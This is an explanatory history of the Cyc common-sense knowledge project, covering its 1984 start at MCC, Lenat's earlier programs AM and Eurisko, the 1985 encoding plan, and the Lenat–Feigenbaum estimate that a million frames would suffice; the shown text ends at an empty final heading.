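# The founding of the Cyc project at MCC in 1984 and what its builders promised

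## How did Cyc come to start at MCC in 1984?

Cyc is a long-running attempt to give computers common sense by writing it down by hand. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford University, began it in July 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of US companies in Austin, Texas. The name comes from "encyclopedia". Lenat planned to spend about ten years entering, in a formal language, the everyday facts and rules that people take for granted, and building a program that could draw conclusions from them. In an example from an older version of Wikipedia's article *Cyc*, someone enters that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die, and the program can then infer that trees die.

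### Expert systems and the rusty car

The artificial intelligence that companies were buying in the early 1980s was the expert system, a program that does a narrow professional task by applying rules from human experts. An engineer would interview a physician, for example, and turn the answers into rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease". The rules went into a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules in a formal language that a program can reason with. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to each case.

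One common way to organise such a store was to use frames, which were also Cyc's first unit of knowledge. A frame is a record for one concept, with named slots that hold values. A frame for a car might have slots for its colour, age and parts, and a link to a more general frame for vehicles, which supplies any values missing from the car's frame.

Suppose somebody tells a program that diagnoses skin diseases that a rusty car has reddish spots. The program may well conclude that the car has measles. Its rules about spots are good, but its knowledge base doesn't include the fact that a car has no skin and cannot catch a virus. The physician never mentioned this in the interviews because no physician has ever needed to. Researchers call this brittleness, the tendency of an expert system to fail badly just outside the cases its builders foresaw. A builder can add a rule that the patient must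 be a living person, but that fixes the problem with cars without preventing other absurd errors.

Lenat also thought that expert systems cost too much to build. At a 2018 meeting of people from the industry, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), he recalled that a knowledge base became harder to keep consistent as it grew. He did not want the time needed to add a rule to keep rising with the number of rules. Every new system also started from nothing. He argued that if someone wrote down once the millions of rules that all the systems needed, the cost of building the next one might fall by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Denny Brown, who had built custom systems at the firm Teknowledge, agreed at the meeting that expert systems were expensive and took a great deal of human labour, but Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp said that better tools had already been cutting the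 time it took to build one.

### What Lenat concluded from AM and Eurisko

Lenat's own research was on programs that make discoveries, and his belief in common sense came largely from watching two of them stop.

The first was AM, short for Automated Mathematician, his doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new ones. AM kept a scored list of possible tasks, took the one with the highest score, applied whichever heuristics fitted, and stored any new concept as a frame. One heuristic was to loosen a concept that had very few examples. Two sets are rarely equal, for instance, so "equal" could become "of the same length", which is close to the idea of a number. AM later reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

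AM then stopped making good discoveries. It drifted back to elementary arithmetic and finally halted with a warning that no remaining task scored above 200. Lenat explained this with a rough calculation. Each good discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the number of discoveries roughly equaled the number of heuristics. AM could not write new heuristics, which limited what it could find.

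Eurisko, which Lenat began in 1976 and continued at Stanford from 1978, was meant to overcome that limit. It stored each heuristic as a separate frame, so that it could alter heuristics and invent new ones. It produced some new circuit designs, and in 1981 and 1982 its fleets won the US championship of a space-battle game called Traveller. Lenat reviewed its results every morning and deleted the heuristics he thought were bad. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller win and Eurisko 40 per cent. But Eurisko used heuristics about heuristics to create new ones, and those also stopped being productive after about a dozen uses.

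Lenat and John Seely Brown of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto tried to explain the pattern in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM had stored its mathematical concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small random change to one of these programs often gives another sensible concept, whereas the same sort of change to a heuristic nearly always gives rubbish. They noticed only while writing the paper that the code behind AM's simplest terms, such as "similar to" and "not often", contained a good deal of knowledge about mathematics. On this reading, AM had depended on knowledge that Lenat had put in without realising it.

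Lenat concluded that people do not run out of ideas the way programs do because they can draw on everything else they know. A doctor, for example, can think of surrounding an infection as a general surrounds an army. Lenat thought a program would need a similar store of knowledge, and he saw no way to give it one except by entering it.

Other researchers doubted Lenat's account of AM. Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that his thesis described the program too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it, and that its workings were probably more complicated than he had said. Lenat and Brown replied that most of the gaps came from putting trivial code into plain English, but they admitted that there were some real inconsistencies and that the code ought to have been available. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalled asking Lenat in the early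 1980s what had gone into AM and what had come out, and not finding the answer convincing. These doubts matter for Cyc because part of the case for it was a diagnosis of why AM had stopped, and outsiders could not run AM to check that diagnosis.

### A consortium against Japan

American companies that feared Japanese competition funded Cyc. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry was backing a "Fifth Generation" project to build a new kind of computer, with artificial intelligence among its aims. Clifford (1984), in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, put the budget at $450 million, most of it from the eight manufacturers taking part. Japanese firms had already taken much of the market for memory chips, so the threat seemed plausible.

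William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, led the response. The IC² Institute's page on *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a history of MCC by David Gibson and Everett Rogers, dates MCC's founding to 1982 and calls it the first for-profit research consortium in the United States. By the time of Clifford's article, MCC had thirteen members, including Motorola, Digital Equipment, Honeywell, RCA and Sperry. Together they sold about $32 billion of electronics a year, only a little more than IBM sold alone. IBM, AT&T and Intel did not join, and one Senate aide suggested to Clifford that fear of IBM and AT&T was also a reason for MCC's creation.

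MCC's members chose Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency and deputy director of the CIA, to lead it. They based it in Austin, which beat 56 other cities, according to the IC² Institute. Lenat said in 2018 that Texas had won them over by offering a new building from the University of Texas, rent-free for ten years, and the use of the governor's jet to fly recruiters around the country. Bivens (1985) wrote in the Philadelphia Inquirer of 13 February 1985 that companies had seldom started amid such fanfare.

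MCC's plans already included room for a project like Cyc. Clifford listed four research programmes. Three of them, on chip packaging, software productivity and computer-aided design, were to last six, seven and eight years respectively. The fourth, Alpha-Omega, included artificial intelligence and was to run for ten years. MCC's members had therefore agreed, at least on paper, to a decade of work on artificial intelligence before Lenat's project began.

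### Which came first, MCC or the 1984 Act?

US companies that pooled research with competitors risked antitrust lawsuits, in which a private plaintiff who won could collect three times the damage suffered. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk. Popular accounts describe MCC as a product of the Act. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, Congress had to rewrite the antitrust laws so that the consortium could form, and the older Wikipedia article says MCC formed to take advantage of the new law. Lenat gave the same order of events in 2018, with Congress acting first and about twenty companies then coming together.

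MCC and Cyc both began before the National Cooperative Research Act became law. MCC existed in 1982. Clifford reported that the Justice Department gave it an informal go-ahead "last December", which must mean December 1982, since other remarks in the article show that he was writing during 1983. Christopher Wright's 1986 law-review article, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, traced the bills. A member of the House introduced the first on 3 January 1983. The House passed its version on 1 May 1984 by 417 votes to none, and the Senate followed on 31 July by 97 to none. President Reagan signed the Act on 11 October, the date also given in the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984). By then MCC was about two years old and Cyc had been running for three months. MCC registered under the Act on 21 December 1984, according to the Federal Register's *Notice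 Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996).

The Act also gave companies less protection than Lenat remembered. He described a promise that nobody would sue the companies for ten years, as long as IBM was not among them, though he may have been half joking about IBM. According to Wright, the Act gave no immunity. It required courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits to competition against its harms, and it limited private plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses if the venture had registered with the government. Wright proposed a time limit as a possible amendment, so the Act almost certainly had no ten-year limit. Clifford had heard that IBM declined to join because it feared more antitrust litigation, but he thought it more likely that IBM had too many trade secrets to lose.

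The Act still mattered, because it reduced a legal risk that MCC's member companies had already decided to take. MCC's supporters were pressing Congress for it in 1983 because the Justice Department's informal approval left them uneasy. Its passage was uncertain then, since the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee was reportedly sceptical, but the member companies went ahead anyway.

### Lenat goes to Austin

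The main source on Lenat's recruitment is Lenat himself. He recalled in 2018 that Inman came to see him at Stanford, looking for principal scientists to coordinate MCC's research. By then, he said, he and a few others, including the computer scientist Alan Kay, had been saying loudly that expert systems would fail to scale up. Inman was offering him the means to do something about it. *Knoesphere*, a 1983 paper by Lenat and four co-authors on building expert systems with encyclopedic knowledge, provides some support for the claim that he was already thinking along these lines.

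Lenat moved to Austin in 1984. The first published plan for Cyc, from 1985, lists Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd as his coauthors. Shepherd stayed with the project, became business manager of Cycorp, the company that later took it over, and married Lenat. Another early recruit threw out the first version of the software and wrote a new one for Symbolics computers, which were built to run Lisp. By the programmer's own account, the new version let several people work on the knowledge base at once, which was unusual then and nearly essential for a project of this kind.

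A 2002 profile in Stanford Magazine said Lenat left Stanford because the job was far too big for one professor and a few graduate students. The 1985 plan similarly argued that the field had understood enough to attempt the task for years, but had lacked better tools and a decade of funding. MCC could offer funding for that long. Lenat remembered about twenty companies paying $2 million to $3 million a year each, or $40 million to $50 million in all. That total is at or just below the bottom of the $50 million to $100 million that Clifford reported as the projected budget, and it had to cover all of MCC, of which Cyc was one project.

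Lenat insisted that none of this money came from the government until MCC's last few years, and he blamed Inman's background for the common belief that it did. Wolfram, for example, calls MCC an industry-government consortium. Clifford's article supports Lenat's account, at least for the beginning, since it describes a joint venture of private firms that might compete with the Defense Department for staff. However, a state university provided MCC's building rent-free.

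### The planning meeting and its numbers

According to the older Wikipedia article, Lenat and Kay organised a meeting at Stanford in 1983 to consider why AI programs kept failing outside their narrow areas. With several of the best-known people in the field, including Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, they reportedly estimated on the back of an envelope that the work Lenat would take on needed between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years (a person-year is one person working for a year). Wolfram similarly writes that the expectation at MCC was "a few thousand person-years".

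Both accounts date from decades later, and the Wikipedia article is the same one that puts the 1984 Act before MCC, so its chronology may be unreliable. Lenat gave different figures at the time. His 1985 plan allowed about 150 person-years for the first two stages, which would take the project to 1993. In 1986 he estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that, which is within the remembered range. The 1985 figure is far below that range, and the plan's omission of whatever was to follow in 1993 can explain only part of the gap.

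Spending 3,000 person-years over ten years would have required an average of 300 full-time people, at a time when MCC employed about 400 in total. The 1985 plan assumed a staff of about twenty. Even so, the meeting may well have happened as described and produced those numbers.

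## What was to be built in ten years, and how?

The 1985 plan called for far less labour than people later remembered, partly because its target was a one-volume desk encyclopedia. In *Cyc*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd proposed to put the contents of such an encyclopedia into a form that a program could reason with, along with the common sense that its writers assume readers have, such as the knowledge that an object can't be in two places at once. The three planned to finish by about 1993.

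Many people cite the plan as a 1986 paper. The issue page for AI Magazine's *Vol. 6 No. 4* (1985) gives 15 December 1985, but the computer science bibliography dblp lists the same issue as Winter 1986, which probably explains the later date. The publisher's separate page for *Cyc* gives 15 March 1985, which must be wrong because *Cyc* describes the project's progress as of "Fall 1985".

Their main example of the benefit was a rule in a medical expert system: if a doctor asks whether a patient has some symptom and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule fails when a patient lies or mishears the question. In an ordinary expert system, somebody has to think of every such exception and type it in. With Cyc, the expert would link the doctor's question to a general frame for querying, which is linked to frames for communicating and remembering. Those frames list what has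 to go right: the listener understands, the speaker wants to communicate, and the memory is accurate. Negating each condition gives the program a list of ways the rule can fail. In the worked example, a handful of frames gave six exceptions. One was that the doctor didn't really want to ask, which the program could mark as unlikely because doctors provide a service to patients.

### The timetable and the labour

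Until about 1988, the researchers themselves would encode some 400 encyclopedia articles, or about 1,000 paragraphs, choosing them to be as different from one another as possible. They expected to have about 10,000 frames by then, half of them for very general concepts. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 99 per cent of the encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles, by copy and edit, that is, by copying a similar existing frame and changing whatever differed. Meanwhile, the researchers would connect Cyc to other AI programs to see whether it helped them, and try out small samples of newspapers, short stories and children's books.

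Systematic work on those other sources would wait until the mid or late 1990s, "if the project is a success", as would the products. Cyc's builders imagined "knowledge utilities" that would supply knowledge as a power company supplies electricity, as well as teaching programs and tools for art and entertainment. Many expert systems would connect to Cyc at that stage, and their specialist knowledge would give it more material for analogies.

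The researchers estimated that entering the knowledge would take 150 person-years. Most articles in a desk encyclopedia are one paragraph long, so 30,000 articles are roughly 30,000 paragraphs. At one paragraph per person per day, a rate they called conservative, that is 30,000 working days, so 150 person-years implies 200 working days per person each year. Thirty people could do the work in the five years from 1988 to 1993, but ten people would need fifteen years. The estimate covers only the people hired to enter knowledge. The researchers expected their own share to go much more slowly, so the whole plan would have taken more than 150 person-years.

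Lenat had been more optimistic two years earlier. *KNOESPHERE*, which he wrote with Borning and other colleagues, proposed encoding the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica, estimated at 300,000 paragraphs. It allowed an hour for each paragraph, or three years for 50 people. That is also 150 person-years, but for ten times as much text. By 1985 the time allowed for a paragraph had risen to a day. At that rate, the 300,000 paragraphs would take 1,500 person-years, which is within the range that people later recalled from the planning meeting. This may be a coincidence, but it shows how much the total depends on the choice of encyclopedia and the guess about speed.

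### Encoding the article on coke

The researchers put each of the first 400 articles through a five-step loop. In *Cyc* they demonstrated the loop on the first article they tried, a three-sentence entry on coke from the *Concise Columbia Encyclopedia*. The entry describes coke as a hard, grey, porous, high-carbon fuel. Coke is made by heating bituminous coal without air, and blast furnaces use it to extract metals from ores.

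The first step was to encode what the article states outright, which gave a frame like this:

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Solid fuel substance |
| Colour | Grey |
| Ingredients | Carbon, in high abundance |
| Hardness | High |
| Porosity | High |
| Used as input to | Smelting |
| Created as residue in | Coking |

Smelting and coking then needed frames too. The coking frame had coal as its input, heating as its operation and coke as its residue, with the conditions that no air is present and the temperature is above 550 degrees. Dozens more frames were needed, because every kind of slot and every concept named in a value also had to have one.

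Ordinary words caused trouble even here. Coke is hard compared with coal but not compared with diamond, so the team replaced "hardness" with a slot that compares coke with other solid fuels. They found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, and made a different slot for each. The wings might be short in absolute terms, for instance, or short compared with those of other water birds. The article's writer had meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do.

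In the second step, the encoder moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it was true. The frames for coking and smelting both included the rule that one applies the operation to the inputs under the stated conditions. That is true of processes in general, so the team moved it to the frame for processes, from which both lower frames could inherit it. They did the same with irrigation, since nearly everything they had written about it was true of transporting anything anywhere. They then quickly added evaporation, cloud formation and rain as further cases of transporting.

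The third step was to write down what the article's writer had assumed that readers know. For coke this included the following:

- If you break a piece of coke in half, each half is still coke.
- Fuels belong together because of what they do, and they can look quite different.
- A process usually starts at one time and stops at another, often when it has achieved its goal.
- People run industrial processes because what comes out is worth more than what goes in.

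Each of these facts may rely on others, so the encoder repeated the second and third steps on them. The authors admitted that this could in principle go on forever, but found that it soon ended in basic facts about everyday physics, economics and human motives. They were surprised by how much economics there was. For example, the entry on coke gives no reason why anyone would bother to make it.

The fourth step dealt with gaps between sentences. The three sentences about Coke had none, since they could come in any order, so the team borrowed an example from McCarthy in which Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To get a program to do the same, the team entered facts about how news of famous people spreads, especially to their allies and enemies. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect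 Wellington to know. The team then asked why anyone passes on news at all, and drafted a hierarchy of human goals, which they called incomplete and naive, with survival and emotional well-being near the top.

The fifth step ran throughout the others. The encoder collected questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, and when Cyc answered one wrongly, the encoder added the missing fact or method of reasoning. The team had noticed the problem with hardness this way. They also planned to occasionally repeat the questions from earlier articles.

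These questions were the main check on the first four steps, in which the encoders relied on introspection to decide what a reader needs to know. Cyc's builders thought introspection was adequate if the encoders worked sentence by sentence. But people are bad at noticing what they take for granted, and the encoders who might overlook a fact also wrote the questions.

### Copy and edit, and "medicine as warfare"

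Treating all 30,000 articles like the one on coke would have taken too much work. The plan depended on later articles needing much less, because most would resemble something already in the knowledge base. To add Britannia metal, an alloy, an enterer would copy the frame for pewter and change the few details that differ. Developers of expert systems already worked this way, but with only a few hundred frames they often found no close match. Cyc's builders expected good matches to become more common as the knowledge base grew. They cited Minsky's remark that people rarely learn "what" and usually learn "which", meaning that we take in something new by comparing it with something we know. Children sometimes make such comparisons badly, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car.

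Copying would also help 50 people use the same slots in the same way. As a further safeguard, Cyc would check entries against explicit rules, such as one requiring every example of a concept to fit its definition. The builders were less sure how anyone would find the right frame to copy among so many, and they were experimenting with three-dimensional graphics and a helmet-mounted display.

They hoped that analogy would speed this up by suggesting which frame to copy and by doing part of the editing. Suppose Cyc has the analogy "medicine as warfare", which someone entered or the program found. The analogy pairs bacteria with enemy soldiers, infection with invasion, and drugs with weapons. Suppose Cyc also has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within. The program looks for a medical counterpart to this rule, finds none, and suggests creating one. It then uses the pairs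 to make most of the substitutions, so a person doesn't have to write the new rule from scratch.

The same method could produce new slots. A frame for bacteria might have a slot for the drugs that work against them, which suggests a slot for the weapons that work against an enemy. To find out what the new slot applies to, the program works through the pairs:

```
makesSenseFor(susceptibleToWeapons)
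  = analogue(makesSenseFor(susceptibleToDrugs))
  = analogue(Bacteria)
  = EnemySoldiers
```

It finds the old slot that corresponds to the new one, looks up what the old slot applies to, and takes that thing's counterpart in warfare.

The program would find analogies by comparing the values in the slots of different frames. Irrigation brings water to plants to help them grow, and teaching brings knowledge to students to help them learn, so the two frames match well. But juries and doughnuts also match, because both come in twelves. The program would need heuristics for choosing which matches to pursue, and Lenat and his colleagues had only begun to sort analogies into types that might each have their own. In 1985 people still did all the copying and editing by hand. Analogy was therefore still unproven, yet Lenat also hoped it would let Cyc keep producing new ideas, which AM and Eurisko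 had stopped doing.

### What had to be true

The authors of *Cyc* listed twelve assumptions. The boldest was that the field already understood representation and inference well enough, which they called both extremely humble and extremely brash. The test was how often they would have to extend Cyc's language to fit new articles. If the extensions did not become rare, they would need to redesign the language, perhaps settling for a simpler one in which some facts were awkward to state. (Lenat did later replace the frame language.)

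They also assumed that they would capture most common sense while encoding the first few hundred articles. Someone encoding the article on panthers, for example, would need almost no common sense that the article on lions hadn't already required. They could check this by counting the new common-sense frames that each article needed. In autumn 1985 the average was still dozens, and they guessed that it would level off at about 0.1. At 0.1 per article, 30,000 articles need 3,000 new common-sense frames, but at two dozen per article they need 720,000. They weren't quite consistent about when the rate would fall. Elsewhere in the plan they expected it to settle only after a few thousand articles, and they expected their own share of the work to supply about half of the common sense. On those figures, the newly hired enterers would have to supply much of it themselves, which is harder than adapting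 an entry on pewter to describe Britannia metal.

The assumption that copy and edit would be enough for the last 99 per cent is harder to assess. The figure of 400 came from the 1983 paper, in which Lenat and colleagues counted that many types of article in the longer part of the Britannica. By 1985 Lenat and his coauthors were defining two articles as the same type if an enterer could easily make one from the other by copy and edit. They conceded that this definition was vague, though after several months they had not needed to revise it much. The claim that 400 examples would be enough was therefore itself a guess about how well copying would work. The real test would be how fast the enterers worked after 1988 and whether they used the slots consistently. Lenat and his coauthors wrote that if the enterers kept failing, it could be fatal to the project unless the researchers found a way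 to enter knowledge ten or twenty times faster themselves or shared the work with other groups.

Cyc's builders admitted that they "may fail in some ways". For example, their ideas about analogy might not scale up. They expected to learn something about building large programs even if they failed. For most of their eight milestones they described what they would do after a failure, but they saw no good alternative to encoding at least one article of each type. If that was not within reach after a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project. They were less strict about whether Cyc would improve other AI programs. If it did not, one possible explanation was that Cyc was still too small, and a critic could not have refuted that until the project was nearly finished.

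In a 1995 article, also called *Cyc*, Lenat recalled that he and Shepherd had started out "knowing we had little chance of success". The plan they published in 1985 contains many warnings, but none that pessimistic. The plan also gives learning by reading only a small role. If the enterers fell badly behind, one of several remedies was to speed up work on connecting Cyc to a language program so that it could "read" some of the remaining articles on its own.

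## Why did Lenat and Feigenbaum think a million pieces of knowledge would be enough?

Lenat and his colleagues based the size of the 1985 plan on the length of a desk encyclopedia. Two years later, Lenat tried to show that a person knows roughly the same amount. He wrote *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build some of the first expert systems. The paper argued that a program's power comes mostly from what it knows, and that a million frames is "about all that people know". Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that, well before a program knew everything, it would be able to learn the rest by reading.

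The ten-page conference paper of 1987 contains the forecast of a million frames, the estimates behind it and a ranking of how sure Lenat and Feigenbaum were. They published a 66-page version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, when they could also report on how the work had gone. In 1987 they had mentioned a large, unplanned effort to represent time, space and belief. The philosopher Jack Copeland, citing the 1991 version in his 1997 critique *Cyc*, wrote that the project had spent its first five years mainly on ontology, which means deciding what basic kinds of things there are and how to represent them.

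### Dendral and the Knowledge Principle

According to the Knowledge Principle, a program does a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last until the program is as good as an ordinary practitioner, and that new knowledge then covers rarer and rarer cases. They wrote that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough to reach an ordinary practitioner's level in many useful tasks, and that doubling the number of rules brings the program much of the way to full expertise.

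They added a bolder hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is", which held that intelligence requires no undiscovered method of reasoning. Lenat had already assumed in 1985 that the field understood inference well enough, and he and Feigenbaum now counted strategies for choosing among methods as more knowledge to write down. The estimate of a million pieces of knowledge depends on this hypothesis, because if intelligence also required something besides knowledge, adding more frames would not supply it.

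Their main evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum had built at Stanford with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others. Dendral works out the structure of a molecule from its formula and from instrument readings. Twenty carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom can join up in a huge number of ways, and Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many candidates remained as the program received more chemistry:

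| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that 43 million processors could also make a blind search 43 million times faster, perhaps by 1995. But even in 1965, researchers could ask chemists how they avoid searching.

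The last step, adding the NMR rules, cut the number of candidates by a factor of more than a million, while the three additions before it together cut it by a factor of 40. The NMR rules are useless without an NMR reading from the sample, so the last step added a measurement as well as knowledge. But the program could not have used the reading to pick out one structure without chemists' rules for interpreting it, so the table is fair evidence for the Knowledge Principle.

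John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had long argued for basing AI on logic, read a draft of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper and objected that everyone had always accepted the need for knowledge of the subject. He thought they must want to assert something stronger. Lenat and Feigenbaum disputed his history in the published paper, writing that the prevailing view in Dendral's early days had credited the reasoning process instead, and gave McCarthy's own proposal, the Advice Taker, as their example.

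### The case for breadth

Every row of the Dendral table is about chemistry, and Dendral worked without everyday facts such as that water flows downhill. The table therefore does not support the claim that mattered most for Cyc. If anything, it shows how far a program can get on narrow knowledge.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, that an intelligent problem solver in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit might use general electronics, look for "leaks" as if the current were water, turn the device off and on, or smack it. Much of this general knowledge is part of what they called consensus reality, the things nearly everyone knows and assumes others know.

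Lenat and Feigenbaum took most of their evidence from language. Someone who hears "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" knows that the speaker was in the air and the statue was not. The listener has to know how big the statue is, what aircraft carry and how people travel, because grammar allows either reading. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it", "it" means the window. A programmer can supply the facts that any one text requires, but the next page requires others. To show how much ordinary prose assumes, they took the lead story in that day's Wall Street Journal, on a lawsuit between Texaco and Pennzoil, and found a metaphor in almost every phrase. For example, the Supreme Court had "dismantled" a protection and pushed Texaco to the "brink".

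McCarthy doubted that metaphor was the main problem, since it is often hard to tell from an old word that has become a technical term. He worried more about how general ordinary words are. "Reading a book" can mean reading a particular copy or reading the work, "writing a book" brings in other meanings, and somebody who wants a book for the plane may have no particular one in mind. A program with perfect grammar could still misunderstand these phrases.

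The other evidence came from machine learning and was Lenat's earlier diagnosis of AM and Eurisko. He and Feigenbaum compared the two programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees.

These examples all show programs failing for lack of common sense, but they don't show that a program with common sense would succeed. Nobody had yet built a knowledge base broad enough to find out. Lenat and Feigenbaum partly admitted this. They wrote that they would be calling the Breadth Hypothesis the Breadth Principle if they had as much hard evidence for it as for the Knowledge Principle. On language, they expected to wait several years "until the evidence is in". Yet in their conclusion they called the evidence for breadth strong.

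Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer to the gap was to build Cyc and find out. Their Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis was that people understand intelligence so poorly that the best way to study it is to put ideas into programs, run them and see what happens. For this to work, the program has to be capable of surprising its builder. Lenat gave one of his own early programs, PUP5, as a bad example. He had designed it to write one particular program, and it could hardly fail to do so, so nobody learned anything from its success. He and Feigenbaum applied the hypothesis to nearly every open question about Cyc, including how big it would have to be. This approach is sensible when an experiment is quick, but building Cyc would take ten years.

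### Why not let the program learn from the start?

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a research programme in three stages. People would slowly build a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading text and absorbing databases. When it had learned everything people could tell it, it would have to do its own research to learn more.

Lenat and Feigenbaum based the stages on three curves, for hand-coding, reading and discovery, which plotted how fast a program can gain knowledge against how much it already has. The curve for hand-coding is nearly flat, because a person adds a frame at about the same speed however large the knowledge base is. It might slope down a little as related concepts become harder to find, or up as people find closer matches to copy and edit. Reading is slow when a program knows almost nothing, but at some point it becomes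 faster than hand-coding. Both curves drop to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, because people have nothing more to tell the program. Discovery is slow at first and speeds up as knowledge grows, though they conceded that no one would know the shape of its curve beyond the frontier until a program got there.

They gave no measurements for any of these curves. The forecast depends on where reading overtakes hand-coding. A decade of typing would be worthwhile if that happened at 300,000 frames, but if it happened at ten million, the builders could meet their target and still have a program that couldn't read.

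The curves also explain why Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't want to start with learning. A program that knows very little learns very slowly because it can't tell which of its new generalisations are worth keeping, a problem they called a Catch-22. Every program until then, including AM and Eurisko, was so near the left-hand edge of the graph that its learning curve was almost level. So people had to build the initial "seed" of knowledge themselves.

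Babies are the obvious counterexample. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that babies don't start from nothing, because evolution has given them brains suited to learning useful facts and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion before the brain gets to work. They thought twentieth-century science probably couldn't explain this head start. The reply is reasonable but leaves open whether someone could build a machine with a similar head start and no hand-written facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum also included the hope that a big enough neural network might work in a list of wishes that the world does not grant. Later language models have made that judgement much harder to defend.

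### Where the million came from

Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that a knowledge base of under a million frames would significantly improve performance, and that building it would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade.

Two person-centuries are 200 person-years, or twenty people working for ten years, at $250,000 per person-year. At 200 working days a year, each person would have to enter about 25 frames a day to reach a million. That is close to the 1985 assumption of one encyclopedia paragraph per person per day. But 200 person-years is far less than the 1,000 to 2,000 that Lenat had estimated in 1986 for completing Cyc. Perhaps the 1987 figure was lower because it was for a significant improvement rather than a finished system.

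They expected readers to find a million insultingly low, and answered that a good deal of what people learn while growing up concerns their own home, family, friends and culture. They also pointed out that a million entries can form a trillion pairs, each of which might yield an inference, though they called this an over-simplification. For the number itself they relied on three estimates, which they described as independent:

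| Source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 30,000 articles × 30 frames each | 900,000 |
| EDR, a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary | 200,000 words × one frame for each of "a few" languages | 600,000 with three languages, 1 million with five |
| Marvin Minsky | 4 long-term memories an hour from birth to age 21 | About 740,000 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't explain why the Cyc estimate assumed 30 frames per article. The figure is close to the 25 per article that the 1985 plan implied for the first 400 articles, which were deliberately varied. If copy and edit worked as Lenat hoped, later articles would need far fewer new frames, and the total would be well under 900,000. If it didn't, 30 might be too low.

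The EDR estimate reaches a million only by counting each language separately. Someone who speaks only English doesn't need a second frame for the Japanese word for "tree", so the same method gives 200,000 for that person.

Minsky's estimate counts sleeping hours. Twenty-one years contain about 184,000 hours, which Lenat and Feigenbaum rounded up to 200,000. They suggested that people may spend some of their sleep organising memories, but that isn't the same as forming new ones. With eight hours of sleep a night, about 123,000 waking hours remain, and at four memories an hour the estimate falls to 490,000. Children sleep more, and an average of ten hours would lower it to 430,000. To reach a million from waking hours alone, a child would have to store eight or nine memories an hour. Leaving out sleep therefore cuts the estimate by a third or somewhat more, which hardly matters if the question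 is whether people know a million things or a billion.

The agreement between the three estimates is the weaker point. Each relies on a rough guess (30 frames, a few languages, four memories), and a modest change to that guess moves the answer by a factor of two or three. The estimates also count different things. A frame can hold many facts, a word may have several meanings, and a memory might be a single fact. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that a writer can assume readers know anywhere from many hundreds of thousands to "a few million" things.

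Counting the brain's neurons and synapses, or the dots in people's mental images, gives much larger estimates. Lenat and Feigenbaum set both aside because nobody knew how neurons store memories or whether mental images really are pictures. A later essay, *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, probably by Minsky himself, estimates the number by area of life. A person may know about a million things in each important area, and it is easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred, so a machine might need a few dozen million items. That need not contradict the earlier figure, since a million frames with thirty facts in each would hold thirty million items.

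The paper estimates that Cyc would need only 20 to 50 per cent of consensus reality, or 200,000 to 500,000 of the million frames. Its reasoning is that a speaker expects a listener to know most of the concepts that come up, and loses patience if the listener often fails several times in a row. If speakers draw on all concepts equally often, a program must know about 30 per cent of them to have a 30 per cent chance of recognising a given one.

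On that assumption, the range looks too low. A listener who knows 30 per cent of concepts will miss three in a row about a third of the time, and one who knows 20 per cent about half the time. Even at 50 per cent, it would happen one time in eight. The range makes more sense if some concepts come up far more often than others and the builders enter those first. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought such an uneven distribution was quite possible, and gave that as another reason to build the knowledge base and find out.

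### How sure were they?

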